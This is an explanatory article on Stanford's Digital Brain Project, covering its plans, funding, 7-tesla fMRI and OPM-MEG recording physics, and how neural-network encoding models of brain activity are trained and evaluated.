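# The Stanford Digital Brain Project: an AI model of the human brain

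## What did Stanford announce?

The Stanford Digital Brain Project is a research programme that Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched on 2 November 2026. Its members plan to scan the brains of about a hundred people and train an artificial-intelligence model on the recordings. According to the project's web page, the institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the model should predict how a person's brain will respond to what they see, hear or do.

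Stanford's announced plan is to build a digital twin of the human brain. A digital twin is a computer model meant to behave like a particular real thing, though people dispute how strictly to use the term. The plan does not include copying a whole person, with a body, a biography and a personality. In link previews, the headline of a report by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, appeared without its last word, as *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The headline on the article itself correctly ends with "human brain".

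The Transmitter also reported that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. If the hours were spread evenly, each participant would spend about 140 hours being scanned, or three and a half 40-hour working weeks.

The money comes from private donors. Mark Stevens, a billionaire venture capitalist, and his wife Mary Stevens provided what the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Neuroscience News* calls foundational support, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai made an additional gift. Trei and Collins reported in *With significant philanthropic investments, Stanford makes major leap forward in the neurosciences* that she and her husband, Joe Tsai, made the lead gift in an earlier round of nearly $250 million for neuroscience at Stanford, and that the institute took their name in recognition.

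Stanford declined to tell The Transmitter how much the project will receive. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out what the university is paying per hour of recording, or whether the money covers all five years. Other large brain projects have been more open about their funding. The Human Connectome Project, an earlier effort to map the human brain's connections, had a stated five-year budget of $30 million, according to Washington University School of Medicine's *Major project maps brain's wiring*.

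### Who is involved

The institute names the psychologists Daniel Yamins and Russell Poldrack as two of the project's leaders. Yamins is also a computer scientist and has been the main public advocate of the idea behind the model. Poldrack studies how the brain produces complex thought and how that breaks down in psychiatric illness. Kalanit Grill-Spector, another psychology professor, is helping to lead the data collection, according to *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily.

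The wider consortium includes Laura Gwilliams, who works in psychology and linguistics; Justin Gardner, a psychologist; and Ehsan Adeli, who holds posts in psychiatry and computer science. Milena Kaestner directs the shared laboratory that houses one of the two scanners. Faculty come from Stanford's schools of medicine, engineering, and humanities and sciences. The project needs physicists to get clean signals out of new instruments, cognitive scientists to design tasks worth recording, and computer scientists to fit a model to the results.

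### Neurons, neural networks and foundation models

Poldrack told Chan that the aim is "a large artificial neural network model", meaning a network made of numbers. The project also involves networks made of cells.

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. The human brain has about 90 billion neurons, according to Washington University School of Medicine, and they communicate across roughly 150 trillion junctions, called synapses. When large groups of neurons are active, they produce side effects that instruments can detect from outside the head, and the Stanford team will record these.

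An artificial neural network is a computer program that borrows the idea loosely. The borrowing has a long history: federal money for research on human cognition unexpectedly laid the groundwork for today's AI, as Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI's rise* (2024) recounts. The network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

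output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*s are the inputs, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. The outputs of some units become the inputs of others. A unit does not represent any particular brain cell. The name "digital brain" makes it easy to forget that a network can predict brain activity well without matching the brain's wiring piece by piece.

Training means adjusting a model's weights until its outputs come close to known right answers. For example, a toy model with a single weight *w* might predict the activity of one patch of brain as *w* times the brightness of a picture. If *w* starts at 1 and the brightness is 2, the model predicts an activity of 2. If the scanner recorded 3, the squared error is (2 − 3)² = 1. Calculus shows that the slope of the error with respect to *w* is −4, so a slightly larger *w* would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05,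 the training program raises *w* by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, to 1.2. The prediction becomes 2.4 and the squared error drops to 0.36. The program then repeats this with more recordings. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, but the principle is the same.

A low error on the training recordings proves little, because a network with enough weights can memorise them, including their random noise. Researchers therefore keep some recordings, called held-out data, out of training and use them only for testing. The difficulty of the test depends on which recordings they hold out. Predicting a person's response to a new film clip, after training on many hours of that person watching other clips, is much easier than predicting the responses of someone with no recordings in the training data.

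A foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. About a year and a half before the launch, the institute's podcast presented the idea of a foundation model of the brain in an episode titled *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. Weiler introduced Yamins's ideas through a study by the Stanford researcher Andreas Tolias and colleagues, who had trained a network on brain activity recorded while mice watched action movies. The network could then predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex, which processes sight, would respond to new visual inputs.

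The mouse study is the project's closest local precedent. Tolias's group modelled one sense in one part of a mouse's brain, whereas the new team wants a single model of many mental functions across the human brain. The team has to build it from signals that scanners detect outside the skull.

### The ten campaigns

The team has divided the recording into ten research campaigns, each meant to add a new domain of mental function to one shared model. The institute describes only the first, "Audio-Visual Scene Descriptions", on the project page. Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgments from memory, and describe what they experienced.

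Describing a remembered scene is designed to combine sight, hearing, attention, memory and language, much as ordinary life does. A traditional brain-imaging experiment tries to isolate one ability, for instance by showing a simplified picture and asking for a button press. The mixed task lets the model learn from abilities as they interact, but it also makes it harder to tell which ability is responsible when part of the brain becomes active. Experimenters can recover some of the control they give up with natural material by keeping the scene the same and varying what participants attend to or have to remember, which is why the institute's emphasis on carefully designed task structure matters.

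Each participant will do the tasks in two kinds of scanner, one after the other. 7T fMRI is good at showing where brain activity happens, and OPM-MEG is good at showing when it happens. The two sets of recordings will therefore come from separate sessions, and the model has to combine them.

It is less clear what the other nine campaigns will contain. *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, a report in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, lists perception, memory, language, movement and decision-making among the functions to be recorded. This account is second-hand but fits the institute's description. Movement and decision-making would go beyond the first campaign. If all 100 people took part in all ten campaigns and the hours were divided equally, each person would spend 14 hours on each campaign, split between the two scanners. The actual division may be quite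 different.

### From design to refinement

The institute describes the work as a cycle with five steps: design, measure, model, validate and refine.

In the design step, researchers build a task that combines several abilities, then measure brain signals and behaviour while participants perform it. Behaviour includes memory judgments and spoken or written descriptions, and the model will have to account for it as well as the brain signals.

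The modelling step begins with scaling curves, which plot how a model's accuracy changes as the data, the model or the computing power grows. A curve that is still climbing suggests that more recording will improve the model, and a flat one suggests that the team should change something else first. The researchers then train the model progressively across participants, instruments and tasks. The announcement's boldest technical claim is the super-resolution hypothesis, which proposes that a model constrained by both kinds of scan and by behaviour will show finer detail than either kind of scan does.

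The team will validate the model in three ways. They will test it on held-out conditions to check that it has learned something more general than the situations in its training data. They will also test it on datasets from other groups, to check that it hasn't merely learned the peculiarities of Stanford's scanners and procedures. Finally, they will compare it with simpler baselines to see whether its predictions are good enough to justify its size, since a much smaller model may sometimes predict nearly as well. The institute's project page gives no target scores for these tests, so readers can't tell what result the team would count as failure.

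In the last step, researchers use the results to update the model and choose the next experiments. Early campaigns can therefore change later ones, which may explain why the institute has so far described only one of the ten.

### What the team promises to deliver

The institute says that nobody can currently predict in detail how a human brain will respond to a given sensory input, mental task, disease or treatment, and that the project aims to change this. In the near term, it promises a model that other scientists can test and challenge. The longer-term goals are to help understand brain disorders and test treatments. Yamins described the clinical aim to Chan as working out where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. The first campaign, as described, covers only sensory input and mental tasks. It does not compare patients with healthy people or include any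 treatment.

The more concrete promises concern sharing. The institute has committed itself to releasing:

- datasets, "with appropriate public or controlled access"
- experimental tasks and protocols that other groups can use and extend
- open-source models, training tools and code
- benchmarks, meaning common tests on which researchers can compare different models

The institute also says that the data and models will be freely available to researchers worldwide, though its wording about controlled access qualifies that somewhat. Under controlled access, scientists usually have to apply for data and accept conditions on their use, so "free" may not mean that anyone can download everything. The institute gives no release dates. Poldrack's record is some reason to take the promises seriously, since his laboratory has helped to build OpenFMRI and Neurovault, two projects for sharing brain-imaging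 data, according to Stanford's *Russell Poldrack*.

The benchmarks could be valuable even if the model disappoints. A common test makes the Stanford team's claims easier to check and lets outside groups see whether their own smaller or differently built models predict the same recordings better.

### Doubts and progress so far

The launch drew scepticism from the start, though the published criticism has so far been rather general. In the summary of its report on the launch, The Transmitter noted that questions remain about the project's scientific utility and feasibility. The institute later listed the article among its press coverage, with a version of the summary that stops just before those questions. Nine days after the launch, The Transmitter published *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), about a division among neuroscientists over whether foundation models that predict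 brain responses will help anyone understand how brains work. That dispute is relevant to Stanford's plan, but it concerns the whole class of models rather than this project specifically.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute presented its OPM-MEG system, along with the 13,000-pound shielded room the system needs, in *A brain-imaging 'Goldilocks'* (2026) in September 2026. Researchers have since been trying out the system. But on 11 November, Chan reported that the team was still waiting for approval from an Institutional Review Board, the ethics committee that must clear research on human participants, before it could recruit anyone. The institute's news list up to 18 November includes no announcement of approval or the start of recruitment.

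The schedule leaves limited room for delay. To collect 14,000 hours in five years, the team would have to record for about 54 hours every week across both kinds of scan.

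## How will the scanners record the brain?

Participants will split their scanning time between two laboratories on the Stanford campus. In one, a 7-tesla MRI scanner will track the oxygen in their blood, which changes where neurons have been active. In the other, a helmet of magnetic sensors will measure the magnetic fields that neurons' electrical currents produce. The blood signal lags the neurons' activity by seconds, and the magnetic signal can't be traced to an exact location.

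### Blood oxygen as a trace of activity

An MRI scanner detects the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, most of them in the body's water. Each nucleus acts as a tiny magnet. In a magnetic field, its axis circles like that of a spinning top, about 43 million times a second per tesla of field strength. A radio pulse makes many nuclei circle in step, and together they give off a faint radio signal that receiver coils around the head detect.

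To locate the source of the signal, the scanner uses gradient coils, which make the field slightly stronger on one side of the head than on the other. Nuclei in different places then circle at different rates, and a computer turns the mixture of frequencies into an image. The image is made up of voxels, each representing the smallest box of tissue that the scanner can measure separately.

Functional MRI takes such images in quick succession and looks for small changes between them. The changes come about in four steps:

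1. A group of neurons becomes active and uses more energy.
2. Over the next few seconds, nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more oxygen than the neurons consume.
3. The local blood now contains less haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen, and without its oxygen it distorts the magnetic field around it.
4. With less distortion, the hydrogen nuclei stay in step for longer and the voxel gives a slightly stronger signal.

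After each radio pulse the signal *S* fades from its starting value *S*₀:

*S* = *S*₀ × e^(−TE/T2\*)

TE is the time the scanner waits before measuring, and T2\* describes how long the nuclei stay in step. If both are 30 milliseconds, the scanner measures 36.8% of the starting signal. If fresh blood then lengthens T2\* to 31 milliseconds, the scanner measures 38.0%, a relative rise of about 3%. fMRI relies on changes of roughly this size, and a small head movement can easily cause a bigger one.

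The blood's response is also slow. After a brief flash of light, the signal in the visual cortex takes about five seconds to peak and another ten or so to settle. Someone listening to ordinary speech has heard about a dozen words by the time the response to the first one peaks. Responses to neighbouring events therefore overlap. For example, one event might produce readings of 0, 0.3, 1, 0.6 and 0.2 at two-second intervals. If an identical event follows two seconds later and the responses add up, the scanner records 0, 0.3, 1.3, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2, which has only one peak. Researchers who know when the events happened can partly separate the responses, but the shape of the response differs between people and between parts of the brain.

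### What a 7-tesla magnet adds

Commercial MRI scanners usually have fields of 1.5 to 3 tesla, according to *fMRI* (2018), an overview of the method. *Ultra-High Contrast MRI* reports that only about 120 of the 60,000 MRI systems worldwide are ultra-high-field, most of them 7-tesla.

A stronger field lines up more of the hydrogen nuclei, so each voxel gives more signal. *Ultra-High Contrast MRI* describes the ratio of signal to noise as rising at least in proportion to field strength, and perhaps with its 1.65th power. Going from 3 to 7 tesla would then multiply the ratio by between 2.3 and 4. Because a voxel's signal depends on its volume, researchers who used the whole gain for finer detail could only shrink a 3-millimetre voxel to between 2.3 and 1.9 millimetres while keeping the same ratio. The effect of blood oxygen on the signal also grows with field strength, which helps further, but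 much of the fine detail in recent 7-tesla images comes from better coils.

Stanford's scanner, a Siemens 7T Terra.X (Impulse Edition), has such coils. Its gradients reach 200 millitesla per metre. Siemens Healthineers, the manufacturer, gives a maximum of 135 for the standard Terra.X. The scanner was delivered to the university's Lucas Center for Imaging in May 2025. Stanford Radiology (2025) described the university as one of two institutions in the United States with this model, and listed Poldrack and Grill-Spector among the key personnel on the federal grant that supported the purchase.

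The best evidence of what this design can do comes from a prototype at the University of California, Berkeley. *Next-generation MRI scanner designed for ultra-high-resolution human brain imaging* (Feinberg, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) describes a scanner with a head-only gradient coil, also called Impulse and also rated at 200 millitesla per metre. A typical fMRI study uses voxels 3 millimetres across, or 27 cubic millimetres. The Berkeley team covered the whole brain with voxels 0.56 millimetres across, or about 0.18 cubic millimetres, and reached 0.35 millimetres by imaging a smaller region.

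At that scale, fMRI begins to show the cortex's internal structure. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is 1.5 to 4.5 millimetres thick and has six layers of neurons, so a 3-millimetre voxel can include all six. Feinberg and colleagues separated activity in different layers of the primary visual cortex, which is only about 2 millimetres thick. But they had custom receiver coils with up to 96 channels, and demonstrating a scanner is easier than collecting thousands of hours of usable data from people watching films.

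Small voxels also take time to record. *fMRI* gives sampling times from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. For example, the 7-tesla study *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus* (2025) used 1.1-millimetre voxels and took one image every 2.34 seconds.

A Stanford group recently chose speed over spatial detail. In *Leveraging high-performance head-only gradients to enable ~2× higher multiband acceleration*, Lin, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the whole brain every 123 milliseconds on an Impulse 7-tesla scanner by capturing 28 slices at once. Their voxels were 2.5 millimetres across, about 12 times the volume of those in the hypothalamus study. The pilot involved one person, who rested in the scanner for four minutes, but the recording still showed several familiar brain networks.

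Sampling faster mainly helps clean up the data; the blood still responds at the same speed. A scanner needs at least two images per cycle to follow a rhythm, so with one image every 2.34 seconds it can't follow anything faster than about 0.2 cycles a second. A heartbeat, at roughly one cycle a second, then shows up as a false slow fluctuation that looks much like brain activity. With an image every 123 milliseconds, the limit rises to about 4 cycles a second, and Lin and colleagues picked out peaks related to the heartbeat at 1.87 and 2.80 cycles a second.

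The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises "millimeter" detail on its project page but doesn't say how often the scanners will record an image. The choice of resolution and speed matters for the model, because using finer voxels, taking images faster or covering more of the brain each limits the other two.

### What the stronger field costs

Air and tissue respond differently to a magnetic field, so the field is uneven near the sinuses and ear canals, and more so with stronger magnets. Because the scanner works out position from frequency, it puts signal from these areas in the wrong place or loses it. In a simple scan, the shift in voxels is the local frequency error multiplied by the time the scanner takes to read out the image. At a resolution of 0.6 millimetres, Feinberg and colleagues could read a line of the image in 0.58 milliseconds with the Impulse coil, against 1.21 with a conventional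 whole-body coil. For an image of 100 lines and an error of 50 cycles a second, that would cut the shift from about six voxels to three, which is still a lot for a scan meant to tell one layer of cortex from the next.

Veins also displace the fMRI signal. They carry blood with altered oxygen levels away from the active neurons, so some of the signal appears downstream of the activity that caused it. For much of its work on layers, the Berkeley team used a method that measures blood volume and is less sensitive to draining veins.

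Head movement does more damage as voxels shrink. A one-millimetre nod moves the brain by a third of the width of a 3-millimetre voxel, but by almost the full width of a 1.1-millimetre one. Movement also changes the distortions in the images, so software can't fully repair them by realigning them. Stanford's first campaign asks participants to describe what they have seen, and people tend to move their heads when they speak. Having them describe the scenes between scans would avoid this problem, but the team would then miss their brain activity during the description.

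The scanner can also be uncomfortable. The Impulse coil has an inner diameter of 44 centimetres, according to *Reassessment of peripheral nerve stimulation thresholds*, and the receiver coils have to fit inside it. Moving in or out of such a strong magnetic field makes some people dizzy. The gradient coils' rapidly changing field drives small currents through the body, which can stimulate nerves and may cause tingling or twitching. At full power the prototype's coil reached 120.6 decibels, so participants needed earplugs that block at least 28 decibels. That leaves about 93 decibels at the ear, which would interfere with a film's soundtrack. Ordinary scans don't need full power, but some of the activity the fMRI records will still be the brain's response to the scanner.

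### Currents and their magnetic fields

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce, so it does not depend on blood. When a neuron receives signals through its synapses, electrically charged atoms flow across its outer membrane and a small current runs along the cell, which creates a magnetic field.

The magnetic field of a single neuron is far too weak to detect from outside the head. But many of the cortex's neurons, the pyramidal cells, lie side by side, so when tens of thousands of them receive signals together, their currents run in the same direction and their fields add up. MEG mostly picks up these incoming currents, because the pulses that neurons send out are so brief that they seldom overlap enough to add up. The fields may largely cancel where neighbouring patches of cortex face each other across a fold.

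The combined field passes through the skull and scalp with little distortion and no noticeable delay, so MEG can follow activity from one millisecond to the next. But the field is so weak that it is hard to detect. Kaestner, whose laboratory runs Stanford's system, told the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute that the signals are around 10 femtotesla, about 6 billion times weaker than the Earth's magnetic field. A femtotesla is a millionth of a billionth of a tesla.

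### How the new sensors work

An optically pumped magnetometer (OPM) shines a laser through a small glass cell of vapour, usually of the metal rubidium. Absorbing the light makes the atoms point the same way, and they then let most of it through. This process is called optical pumping. A magnetic field tips the atoms out of line, so they absorb more light and less reaches a detector behind the cell. The amount of dimming gives the strength of the field.

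The older sensors are superconducting circuits that work only at about −269 °C, so they sit in a bath of liquid helium inside a rigid helmet. Kaestner described the helmets as four or five feet tall. Their insulation keeps the sensors a few centimetres from the scalp. OPMs need no helium and only a thin layer of insulation, so a technician can place them almost directly on the head and arrange them to fit its shape. This makes recording from children much easier.

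The closeness matters because the field of a small current falls off roughly with the square of the distance. For a source 2 centimetres below the scalp, a sensor half a centimetre above the scalp is 2.5 centimetres away and one 3 centimetres above the scalp is 5 centimetres away, so the nearer sensor measures a field about four times as strong. For a source 7 centimetres down, the field at the nearer sensor is less than twice as strong. OPMs therefore improve recordings of the outer cortex much more than recordings of the deep brain.

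Each older sensor is generally less noisy than an OPM and tolerates stronger background fields. Older systems can also have more channels. The Martinos Center's *Research Facilities* page lists a 306-channel MEG system in Boston, separately from the center's newer OPM equipment. Stanford's helmet has 144 sensors, which Gwilliams believes is more than any other OPM system in the world.

OPMs of this kind work only in a magnetic field close to zero, so the room has to be shielded. Without shielding, the sensors could pick up a passing bus. The Koret Human Neurosciences Lab's *OPM-MEG Facility* page describes both passive shielding, which is metal that leads outside fields around the room, and active shielding, which uses coils to cancel what gets through. Kaestner said the shielding metal is 25 centimetres thick. Solid metal walls that thick would weigh many times the room's 13,000 pounds,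 so the figure presumably includes gaps between thinner layers. Optical fibres light the room, air tubes carry sound to the participant's headphones, and a projector shines pictures through a small hole in the wall.

The institute emphasizes that people can move while wearing the sensors, but movement adds error to the recording. Suppose a field of one nanotesla, or a million femtotesla, remains in the room. If a participant tilts their head and the amount of that field one sensor measures changes by 1%, the sensor registers a change of 10,000 femtotesla, a thousand times the signal Kaestner described. Active shielding and software can remove much of this error, but a participant who keeps still will give cleaner data than one who doesn't.

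### Why the source of a magnetic signal is ambiguous

Published accounts of the system's precision differ. Kaestner called OPM-MEG "the best of both worlds" and said it gives a good idea of location at the millimetre scale, while Chan reported that it struggles to track where a signal comes from. Both can be right, because researchers can estimate the position of a small patch of cortex quite closely when it dominates the signal, but during a film many patches are active at once and their signals are hard to separate.

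Researchers usually write the problem as

**b** = **L** **j** + noise

Here **b** is the list of sensor readings at one moment, **j** is the list of unknown currents in the brain, and **L** is a table of how strongly each current would affect each sensor. Researchers can calculate **L** from physics once they know the shape of the head and the position of the sensors, so the Koret laboratory has equipment for lining up the sensors with a participant's MRI scan. But if they divide the cortex into 10,000 patches, they have 144 readings and 10,000 unknowns.

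Suppose one sensor measures two patches, and its reading is twice the current in the first plus the current in the second. If the reading is 4, the currents could be 2 and 0, 1 and 2, or 0 and 4. All of these fit the reading exactly, so measuring more carefully can't show which is correct.

Researchers have to add an assumption. A common one is that, of all the current patterns that fit the measurements, the brain produces the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the miniature case this gives 1.6 and 0.8. If the true values were 2 and 0, the method has spread one patch's activity over both, and real MEG images show this sort of blur. Researchers can instead assume that only a few patches are active, which gives sharper images but can put the activity in the wrong place if the assumption is false.

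Extra sensors would narrow the range of currents that could have produced a measured field, but never to a single answer. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed in the nineteenth century that different patterns of current inside a conductor can produce the same field outside it. Some patterns produce no magnetic field outside it. In a perfectly round head, for example, MEG could not detect a current pointing straight out towards the scalp. The Stanford team hopes that fMRI can supply the missing information about location when a model has to fit both kinds of scan.

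### Two sessions instead of one

The team has little choice but to record the two signals separately, because a 7-tesla field is about 700 trillion times stronger than the signals the OPM helmet has to detect. Some research groups record EEG, which measures the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, inside an MRI scanner. This captures EEG and MRI data at the same time, but the scanner interferes heavily with the EEG, which also locates brain activity less precisely than MEG.

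Recording MRI and MEG in separate sessions prevents the team from matching the two recordings moment by moment. Part of a person's response to a scene is much the same every time they see it, but the rest depends on whether they are tired, bored or distracted. If their attention drifts for ten seconds in the MRI scanner, the MEG recording won't show that lapse, because it comes from another session with different lapses. Researchers can match only the responses that are common to both sessions. Averaging over repeated viewings brings out those responses, but it also removes much of the moment-to-moment variation that makes one person's brain activity different from another's.

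Repetition is a particular problem for a campaign about memory, because a participant can see a scene for the first time only once. If the team shows the same scenes in both scanners, participants already know what happens by the second recording. If it shows different scenes, no moment in one recording directly matches a moment in the other. The team could start half the participants in each scanner so that familiarity doesn't always favour the same method, but each person would still see the scenes for the first time in only one scanner. The surroundings also differ, since participants lie in a loud, narrow tube for one recording and wear a helmet in a quiet room for the other.

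### What neither scanner can detect

Neither method detects single neurons. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, so even the prototype's 0.56-millimetre voxels would each contain thousands. For example, if one neuron responds to leftward movement and its neighbour to rightward movement, their voxel may give the same signal whichever is active. fMRI also can't easily distinguish neurons that excite their neighbours from neurons that inhibit them, because both use energy.

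MEG detects little from deep brain structures. The amygdala, which is involved in fear, and the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, lie far from the sensors, and many cells in the deep brain are not aligned in a way that lets their magnetic fields add up. Researchers have reported signals from these areas, but these signals are faint and hard to separate from those of the cortex above. fMRI can record deep structures, as the hypothalamus study shows, but the newest equipment helps less there. Feinberg and colleagues found that their larger receiver arrays improved the signal near the brain's surface but not at its centre. For much of the deep brain, the model will therefore have fMRI's slow signal but almost none of MEG's fast signal.

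The scanners also miss the brain's chemistry. Neurons influence each other by releasing substances such as dopamine and serotonin, and neither blood oxygen nor a magnetic field shows which substance a cell has released. Positron-emission tomography, which follows a radioactive tracer through the body, can measure some of this, but *fMRI* notes that a single image can take as long as a minute. Many psychiatric drugs act on these substances, and Stanford's scanners would pick up only the later effects on currents and blood. Even these effects can mislead, since caffeine narrows the brain's blood vessels, and coffee before a session can therefore change the fMRI signal for reasons that have little to do with what the neurons are computing.

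## How is a neural network trained to predict brain activity?

A scanning session produces a record of what the participant saw, heard and did, and a matching record of what the scanner measured. An encoding model predicts the measurements from the participant's experience and behaviour. Researchers can build one by training a neural network on an ordinary task, such as recognising objects in photographs, and then relating the network's internal activity to the brain's. They can also train the network directly on brain recordings, as Stanford plans to do.

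### Networks trained on a task

A network that names the objects in photographs takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a label such as "cat" or "dog". Training turns the units in between into detectors of useful patterns. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges, and units in later layers to textures or parts of objects. Together, their outputs form a list of numbers, called features, that describes the picture.

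To compare the network with a brain, researchers show the same pictures to both and check how well the network's features predict the activity of each voxel or neuron. Yamins told Weiler in 2025 that good AI models were "by far today's best state-of-the-art quantitative models of the actual brain", although nobody had trained them on brain data.

Yamins explained this as a kind of convergent evolution. If there are only a few good ways to do a hard task, evolution and AI training may both end up with one of them. But Yamins did not claim that networks and brains perform similar computations, because researchers disagree about what would count as similar.

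A network trained in this way need not resemble the brain in respects that don't affect the task. *New Stanford center bridges neuroscience and data science to decode the brain* (Weiler, 2025) describes an example from Grill-Spector's work. Networks can imitate the responses of the visual cortex quite well, but they don't reproduce its layout, in which neurons that respond to similar stimuli are grouped in patches. Grill-Spector's team and Yamins gave each artificial neuron a position on a simulated sheet of cortex and trained the network to keep its connections short. The network then developed patches like those in primate brains.

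This approach also needs an AI system that can do the task, because otherwise there is no network to compare with the brain. In the Stanford guest lecture *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, Nayebi (2026) listed planning, adaptive control of movement and lifelong learning among the animal and human behaviours that engineers had yet to reproduce.

### From features to voxels

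Researchers usually write the basic encoding model as

**y** = **W** *f*(**s**) + noise

Here **s** is the stimulus, such as a film frame, and *f*(**s**) is the list of features the network computes from it. **y** is the recorded response, with one number for each voxel or sensor. **W** is a table of weights, fitted separately for each person, that sets how much each feature contributes to the predicted response at each voxel or sensor.

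For example, suppose a frame scores 0.8 on a feature that detects faces and 0.2 on one that detects movement. If a voxel's weights for these features are 2 and 1, the model predicts a response of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.8. Because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, researchers who model fMRI also include the features from several seconds earlier, each with its own weight.

In the task-trained approach, *f* stays fixed and researchers fit only **W** to the brain recordings. But even this can go wrong, because a network may have thousands of features and many of them rise and fall together. Suppose a voxel responds to faces and ignores eyes. Most pictures of faces also contain eyes, so the two features are hard to separate:

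| | Face feature | Eye feature | True response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Picture 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.3 |

The recording for the second picture contains a little noise. The only weights that fit both recordings exactly are −2 for faces and 3 for eyes. If the participant sees a close-up of an eye, with a face score of 0 and an eye score of 1, the model predicts a response of 3, but the correct response is 0.

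Regularised fitting reduces this problem by penalising large weights. In its most common form, ridge regression, the computer looks for the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + *λ* × sum of squared weights

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 0.1, the weights in the example become 0.48 and 0.62, and the prediction for the close-up falls from 3 to 0.62, which is still wrong, but much less so. However, the model no longer fits its training data exactly, and too large a *λ* would push every prediction towards zero. Researchers usually try several values of *λ* on a part of the training data that they have set aside, and keep the one that gives the best predictions.

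### Yamins's case for training on the brain

Yamins described the change to Weiler as a move from a theoretical science to an empirical one. When a network trained to recognise objects also predicts activity in part of the brain, researchers gain a theory that this part behaves as if it were optimised for recognising objects. But nobody has adjusted the network to match the brain, and evolution and social life shaped the brain for much more than labelling photographs or predicting text, so some mismatch is almost inevitable. Training on brain recordings reduces that mismatch directly.

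The training program now adjusts both *f* and **W** in the equation. Every error in predicting a voxel's activity leads to small changes throughout the network, including in the layers that determine its features. The network can therefore learn to detect a pattern that some part of the brain responds to, even if that pattern is useless for recognising objects.

According to Yamins, researchers didn't do this from the start because they had far too little data. At one image every two seconds, 70 hours of fMRI would give 126,000 readings of each voxel, though neighbouring readings are so alike that they are partly redundant. That is still plenty for fitting a thousand weights per voxel on top of fixed features, but very little for learning to see from scratch. At a Stanford symposium that Weiler reported on, Tolias similarly argued that the supply of data, not the size of the networks, currently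 limits digital models of the brain.

The argument for training a network on brain data is strong if the goal is accurate prediction, but weaker if the goal is a theory, because a network fitted to recordings can match them without showing what the brain's activity is for. Yamins presented the successes of task-trained networks as the foundation for the digital brain, so training on brain data doesn't require abandoning those networks.

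Researchers have already combined the two approaches. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduced Meta's TRIBE v2, which was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. According to the technology news site The Decoder, three networks already trained on video, audio and text process the stimulus first, and the part trained on brain data works from their output. The brain recordings are then needed only for what the model can't learn from other data.

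A network can also be trained on recordings without any stimulus. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) flattened the folded surface of the cortex into a two-dimensional map, which turned each fMRI scan into a kind of video. They hid parts of these 2,300 hours of video and trained a network to fill them in. Such a network learns which patterns of activity tend to occur together, but it needs some further training before it can predict how a brain will respond to a film.

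### One network for many brains

Brains differ in size, shape and layout, so the thousandth voxel in one person's scan has no exact partner in another's. A common solution is to share most of the network and give each participant a separate final layer:

**y**ᵢ = **W**ᵢ *f*(**s**) + noise

The subscript *i* identifies the person. Researchers train the shared layers, *f*, on recordings from all the participants, but fit the final layer, **W**ᵢ, only to person *i*'s recordings. If 100 people each contribute 70 hours of fMRI, *f* is trained on 7,000 hours. To add another person, researchers can keep *f* fixed and fit only a new final layer, which takes much less scanning than training a whole network.

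The design assumes that people differ mainly in where and how strongly they respond to the same features. Suppose a musician's brain distinguishes two chords that sound alike to everyone else in the study. If *f* gives both chords the same features, the model will predict the same response to both, whatever the value of **W**ᵢ. The training program could add a feature that distinguishes the chords, but that feature would reduce the error for only one participant in a hundred.

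This fits what Yamins told Weiler, that the model should capture common features of how people process information. The tasks would cover things that seem easy for people, such as understanding speech or opening a bottle, but not complicated life decisions.

### Testing and the noise ceiling

Researchers test a trained model on data withheld from training, usually by calculating the correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

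Holding out whole films makes a better test than holding out random seconds of them, because the blood's response to an event lasts about 15 seconds. If researchers held out random seconds, the training data would contain most of the response to the events being tested, and the model could score well by filling in gaps between readings. Stanford's plan to test on held-out conditions is stricter still, if "conditions" means tasks or kinds of scene that weren't in the training data.

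Even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1, because no model can predict random noise. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling. Researchers estimate this ceiling by playing the same clip to a participant twice and checking how closely the two recordings agree.

Suppose the two recordings correlate at 0.5. They have the same response to the clip in common, but each has its own noise. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in each recording, a measure of how much it fluctuates, comes from the shared response and half from noise. A perfect model would predict the shared response exactly. Its correlation with one recording would be the square root of the shared fraction:

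√0.5 ≈ 0.71

If a real model scores 0.4, it explains 0.4² = 0.16, or 16%, of the variance in the recording. Only 50% of the variance was predictable, so the model explains 0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 32% of the explainable variance. Some researchers instead divide the score by the ceiling, which gives 0.4 ÷ 0.71 = 57%. A reader therefore has to know which calculation a paper uses.

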